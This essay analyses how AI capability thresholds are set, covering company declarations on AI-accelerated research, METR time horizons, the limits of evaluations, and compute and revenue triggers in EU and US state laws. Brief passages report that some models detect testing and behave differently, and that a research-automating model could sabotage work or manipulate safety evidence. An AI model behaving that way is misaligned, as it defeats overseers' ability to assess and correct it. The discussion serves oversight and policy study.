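There is a good case for counting expected progress. As Zinner points out, by the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for proof will add its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing. A company with this much freedom could also delay an inconvenient declaration by forecasting slower progress.

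The practical consequences are also unclear. Anthropic said that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy requires outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model that crosses the AI research threshold counts as highly capable. Since Anthropic based its declaration on future models, it could argue that no current model triggers this requirement.

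### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index was rising steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

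Both companies therefore looked mainly at the trend in an index of capabilities and then asked what had caused any departure from it. Their answers may differ because the companies are in different situations. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, guessed that AI was speeding up Google DeepMind much less than Anthropic because Google DeepMind's models were worse at coding and at working as agents.

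The timing of the two assessments could also matter. One model above the trend could be a lucky success or the start of a faster trend, and nobody can tell which until later models arrive. Anthropic faced the same question after Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump in an otherwise constant trend. Adding its recent internal models made that reading untenable and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Google DeepMind's steady trend would be more convincing if outsiders knew which unreleased models it included.

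In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both his statement and the October report could be true, because AI could be doing more of the research while progress continues at the same rate, if new ideas are becoming harder to find. Even so, his statement makes "no significant speed-up" a poor summary of how much the company now depends on AI.

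### Time horizons

Time horizons measure the length of task that a model can complete unaided, which an index score doesn't show. Richard Ngo proposed a related definition of AGI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI would have to beat them at running a large project. Like DeepMind's levels, this definition replaces a single threshold with a scale, but the scale is measured in time.

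METR turned task length into a measurement, mostly for software work. It asks skilled people to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model usually succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the model's probability of success is 1/2, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person six hours.

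The time horizon falls sharply at higher success rates. METR estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at 6 hours 34 minutes for 50% success but only 55 minutes for 80%. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.7. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 35 seconds. That estimate is too far from most of the data to be reliable, but it shows that a long 50% horizon is little evidence that a model can do work that has to be right almost every time.

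In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If success rates fell with task length as they did for GPT-5.2, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of just under four hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would then reach 27 hours about ten months after the 50% horizon did.

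The success rate a research team needs from a model depends on how easily the team can recognise a failure. A team that can test every result automatically can run the model four times on a problem and keep a result that works. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 50% success rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true chance is lower. A team that can't easily recognise a bad result needs a model that is usually right the first time. Much research is like this, because an experiment can run without errors and still test the wrong thing.

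A model with a 27-hour horizon also isn't necessarily a 27-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because his term covers most cognitive tasks, not just software tasks with checkable answers. This is a reason not to define automated research by time horizon alone. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a related measure as an early checkpoint: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models have since passed that range, but Anthropic says they are still not close to replacing its researchers.

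### What tests can miss

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that passes can do the task under those conditions, but one that fails might have passed with a better prompt, more time or different software. How far the result falls below the model's actual ability depends on how well the testers elicit that ability. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.

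Safety thresholds rely heavily on models' failures in tests, because a developer that wants to release a model without further safeguards has to show that it lacks the dangerous ability. When METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, it rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also showed poor judgement about which ideas were good. *RSP Evaluations* notes that the testers had very little time, so four is a minimum. The poor judgement is weaker evidence of safety, because more time or a better set-up might have corrected it.

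Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not show how they will behave in use.

Anthropic's condition on the speed of progress avoids some of these problems. It depends on what happens when thousands of employees use the models every day for work they care about, which elicits the models' abilities far more thoroughly than any test. But the company gets this evidence only once the models are in use, when some of the danger may already be present. Tests of ability provide evidence earlier but miss more, so a company needs both tests and evidence from use.

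### Evidence from inside the models

Developers have begun to include evidence from inside their models in system cards, mainly to assess alignment, meaning whether a model's goals and behaviour match what its developer intended. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes how Anthropic suppressed certain internal representations during safety tests to find out whether the model's good behaviour depended on them. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. Observing behaviour alone could not have revealed this dependence, so developers can use internal evidence to correct a test result even when they can't use it to explain the whole model.

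None of the three frameworks requires such evidence to determine whether the AI research threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy includes interpretability in the "systematic alignment assessments" the company plans to carry out after the threshold is crossed. This is sensible because, if models double the pace of AI progress, the dangers of moving too fast are the same whatever computations produced the speed-up. Researchers also can't yet identify an ability as broad as doing research by examining a network's internals.

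Evidence from inside a model matters more for deciding whether it is safe to continue past the threshold. A model that does a large share of a company's research would have many chances to sabotage it, and might also produce much of the evidence the company uses to judge whether the model is safe. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers at this stage consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. Examining the models' internals could provide a partly independent check. The check would be less independent if the same models carried it out, and AI agents already write many of the neuron descriptions that interpretability researchers use.

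## Legal triggers based on compute, revenue and capability

The thresholds in company safety policies bind only the companies that adopt them. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to any developer whose model took more than a set amount of computation to train. The three state laws also set a condition on the developer's revenue. Campaigners and some members of Congress also want rules for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, so they have to define a system that nobody has yet been able to test.

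### Why legislators count computation

A company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it does what the law regulates. Test scores come too late for this, because a developer can only test a model that exists. A developer can estimate training compute earlier, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate a model's compute before its main training run begins.

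Measuring compute also lets officials avoid defining intelligence. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its behaviour, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. When the Commission explained how companies should apply this definition, it decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible, so it used training compute and the kind of output a model produces. It called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but one that combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single number.

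California's SB 53 sets similar criteria for the officials who will review its definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, they must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two. Verification is harder because developers often keep their figures secret, but a very large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are difficult to hide.

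### The European presumption

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). The legal criterion is therefore capability, and training compute is evidence of it that the developer can rebut.

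According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, which can submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities that make it risky. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

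The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Of these, Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* mentions the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output. The annex also lists benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users, and presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The criteria cover a model's resources, behaviour and effects, but not how it works internally.

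A developer in this class must evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

Under a lower threshold, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>. The final guidelines explain that the models below 10<sup>23</sup> on which the draft had relied came from academics and nonprofits, and the Commission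 thought these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Still, the final threshold covered at least 201 models, according to a count by Epoch AI cited in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Behaviour also takes precedence over the lower compute threshold when the two conflict. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. The model exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be capable of a wide range of tasks.

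### Three state laws with one definition

California, New York and Illinois use almost identical wording. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

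| Law | Compute condition | Revenue condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10<sup>23</sup>, as an indication | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million for the fuller duties | All frontier developers: a report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
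| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million for the fuller duties | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours, and registration for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million for the fuller duties | As in New York, with the safety framework and a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028 |

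According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent to the audit.

The three laws define catastrophic risk, roughly as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They set no capability threshold themselves, but require each large developer to publish its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. Compute and revenue determine which developers must do this. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. This gives company thresholds some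 legal force, but a developer can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the heavier paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger because a company can train a powerful model before it sells anything. The Commission assumes in its guidelines that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves half of that in training. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or about $112 million at $2 an hour. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could afford that. It would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois wouldn't apply to it because they cover only large frontier developers.

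New York's original law would have covered this start-up. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

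### A worked example

For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token: two to run the network forwards and four to work out how to adjust it.

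Suppose a developer plans a model with 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters and 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Then

*C* ≈ 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

This is 3.6 times the European threshold and 36% of the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission before it began training, but the model would not count as a frontier model in the three states. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> with a model of the same size, the developer would need to train it on about 4.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens.

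The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin makes no difference here, but a developer that reported 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold.

The formula also overstates training compute if it counts every parameter of a model that uses only some of them for each token, as many models now do. DeepSeek's V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well above the European threshold. The training actually took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the threshold.

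### How ability comes apart from compute

V3 also illustrates how better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. V3 appeared five months later and used less than a tenth as much, yet DeepSeek reported that it matched or beat Llama on most of the tests it ran. A regulator relying only on the 10<sup>25</sup> line would have covered Llama but not the apparently stronger V3.

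Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years later using only about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and none of the state laws would apply to the new model.

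Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, widens the gap further. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and used its worked solutions to train a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, it scored 47%. Much of the small model's ability therefore came from the computation used to train R1.

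The Commission's guidelines leave out the computation used to train the "parent" model, but they count the computation used to generate training text that isn't public. If the 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> model in the worked example privately generates 10<sup>12</sup> tokens of training text, this takes about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, since the model only has to run forwards. Training a new model of 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters on 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, including the generated text, then takes another 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about a quarter of the European threshold. Including the parent's training would bring it to almost four times the threshold.

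New York's law had one provision aimed at capable models that are cheap to train. The State Senate's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and the version that became law in December 2025 limited this to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The 2026 amendment, which aligned the law with California's, removed the provision.

None of these laws counts the computation a model uses once it is in use. GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort, with the same trained network. A company can therefore improve a model's performance for customers without increasing the computation that counts under these laws. The laws do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but this may be a small part of the total.

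Modifications that use little compute raise a similar difficulty. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in the worked example, this threshold is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A company could teach the model a dangerous skill with a tiny fraction of that compute.

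### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute limits can accept all these examples and still think the limits useful. A compute limit can pick out models that deserve a closer look, and tests can then establish what those models can do. For a given developer at a given time, more training compute usually produces a more capable model. A frontier developer is also unlikely to stay just under the limit to avoid paperwork, because it would be giving up capability that its customers pay for.

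The strength of this defence depends on what happens to the filter's mistakes. If it wrongly includes a weak model, the developer has to write some unnecessary reports, though in Europe it can ask the Commission for an exemption. Wrongly leaving out a dangerous model is more serious. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, but officials in the three states have no such power. In California, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not a frontier model, however well it can attack computer networks. The comparison with a scanner therefore fits the European law much better than the American ones.

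The states' approach gives developers more certainty. A developer in California can calculate whether the rules apply to it, whereas one in Europe has to guess how the Commission will use a list of criteria. That certainty may outweigh the approach's drawbacks while the duties consist mainly of publishing documents and reporting accidents, but the approach would be harder to defend if the same threshold decided which models a company could release.

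### Which way the line should move

All four laws provide for revision, but most changes depend on later decisions. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Officials in New York and Illinois will include recommended updates in yearly reports beginning in 2028 and 2029.

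The Commission has been slow to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> at the end of July.

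It isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to identify the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as developers spend more on training. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this aim, and says the models in the class may change with the state of the art and society's ability to adapt. On this view, a threshold that covers tens of models is too low.

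A compute threshold meant to catch any model that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall over time. The knowledge needed to make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist, and improved algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to supply it. California's legislators recognised this in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and could need further legislation.

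A single compute threshold can't identify both the leading developers and the models with dangerous skills for long. Legislators could keep a rising compute threshold for the leading developers and add a fixed test for dangerous skills that applies to models of any size. This test would need agreed methods and someone to run it, which is the difficulty that compute thresholds were meant to avoid.

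### Defining a system that nobody has built

A ban on superintelligence can't be based on examples, so its scope depends on its wording. The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition corresponds to the top level of DeepMind's scale.

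A bill in Congress uses the same word for something much weaker than the statement describes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. A system that could easily be altered to have all three features also counts. Many researchers would call the second feature AGI, and Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that existing models already have it.

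In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement that defines superintelligence as any AI with abilities superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition identifies the reason for banning superintelligence more directly than a comparison with human performance does. However, it is useless as a test because nobody could safely confirm that a system met it.

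Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, interprets AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from systems that have a high degree of all three. A self-driving taxi is autonomous but narrow. A program that predicts protein structures is highly capable in one field but isn't autonomous. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject may be general and intelligent, but it has little autonomy because it only responds to prompts.

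A practical advantage of this definition is that developers can see what they could leave out. A company could still build an excellent general adviser, as long as the adviser didn't act independently. But autonomy can be easy to add. A programmer can put a model inside a harness that keeps giving it the next step of a task, so the same network could be permitted in one product and forbidden in another. A rule based on Aguirre's definition would have to cover the whole system, and probably also models that others could easily make autonomous.

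All four definitions concern what a system can do or cause. Three of the proposals also set a limit on computation, which officials could check much earlier.

| Proposal | What officials could check beforehand | What they could establish only once a system exists |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing that it specifies | Whether the system far outperforms everyone at almost everything |
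| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Whether training will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Autonomy, performance across domains, ability to modify itself |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Whether training will exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and where large groups of chips are | Whether the system could destroy humanity |
| Aguirre's proposal | Whether training will exceed 10<sup>27</sup> operations, or running the system 10<sup>20</sup> a second | Whether autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high |

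The statement calls for a prohibition without drafting one, so it understandably leaves enforcement open. The bill would require developers of systems above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence itself. Officials would know in advance which systems to evaluate, but they would look for signs of superintelligence only after a developer had trained the system.

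MIRI and Aguirre both propose hard limits, and the thousandfold difference between them reflects how much risk each accepts. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would rule out the model in the worked example and even DeepSeek's V3. It leaves a wide margin for error but would ban the training of many models that people already use safely. Aguirre's limit would allow almost all current work but leaves a smaller margin. Neither limit follows from a definition of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs.

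Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. If they became three times as efficient every year, then in a little over three years a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one trained today with 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because officials can count chips in a data centre but can't easily tell what a small group of researchers is working on.

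A capability definition could still work before a model is trained if the law applied it to a weaker system. For instance, a law could forbid developers from training a more powerful model once an existing one passed a stated test of autonomous research. The threshold for passing would have to be low enough to allow for the next model's improvement. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a government that tested models once a year would need to set the threshold at a tenth or less of the task length it considered dangerous.
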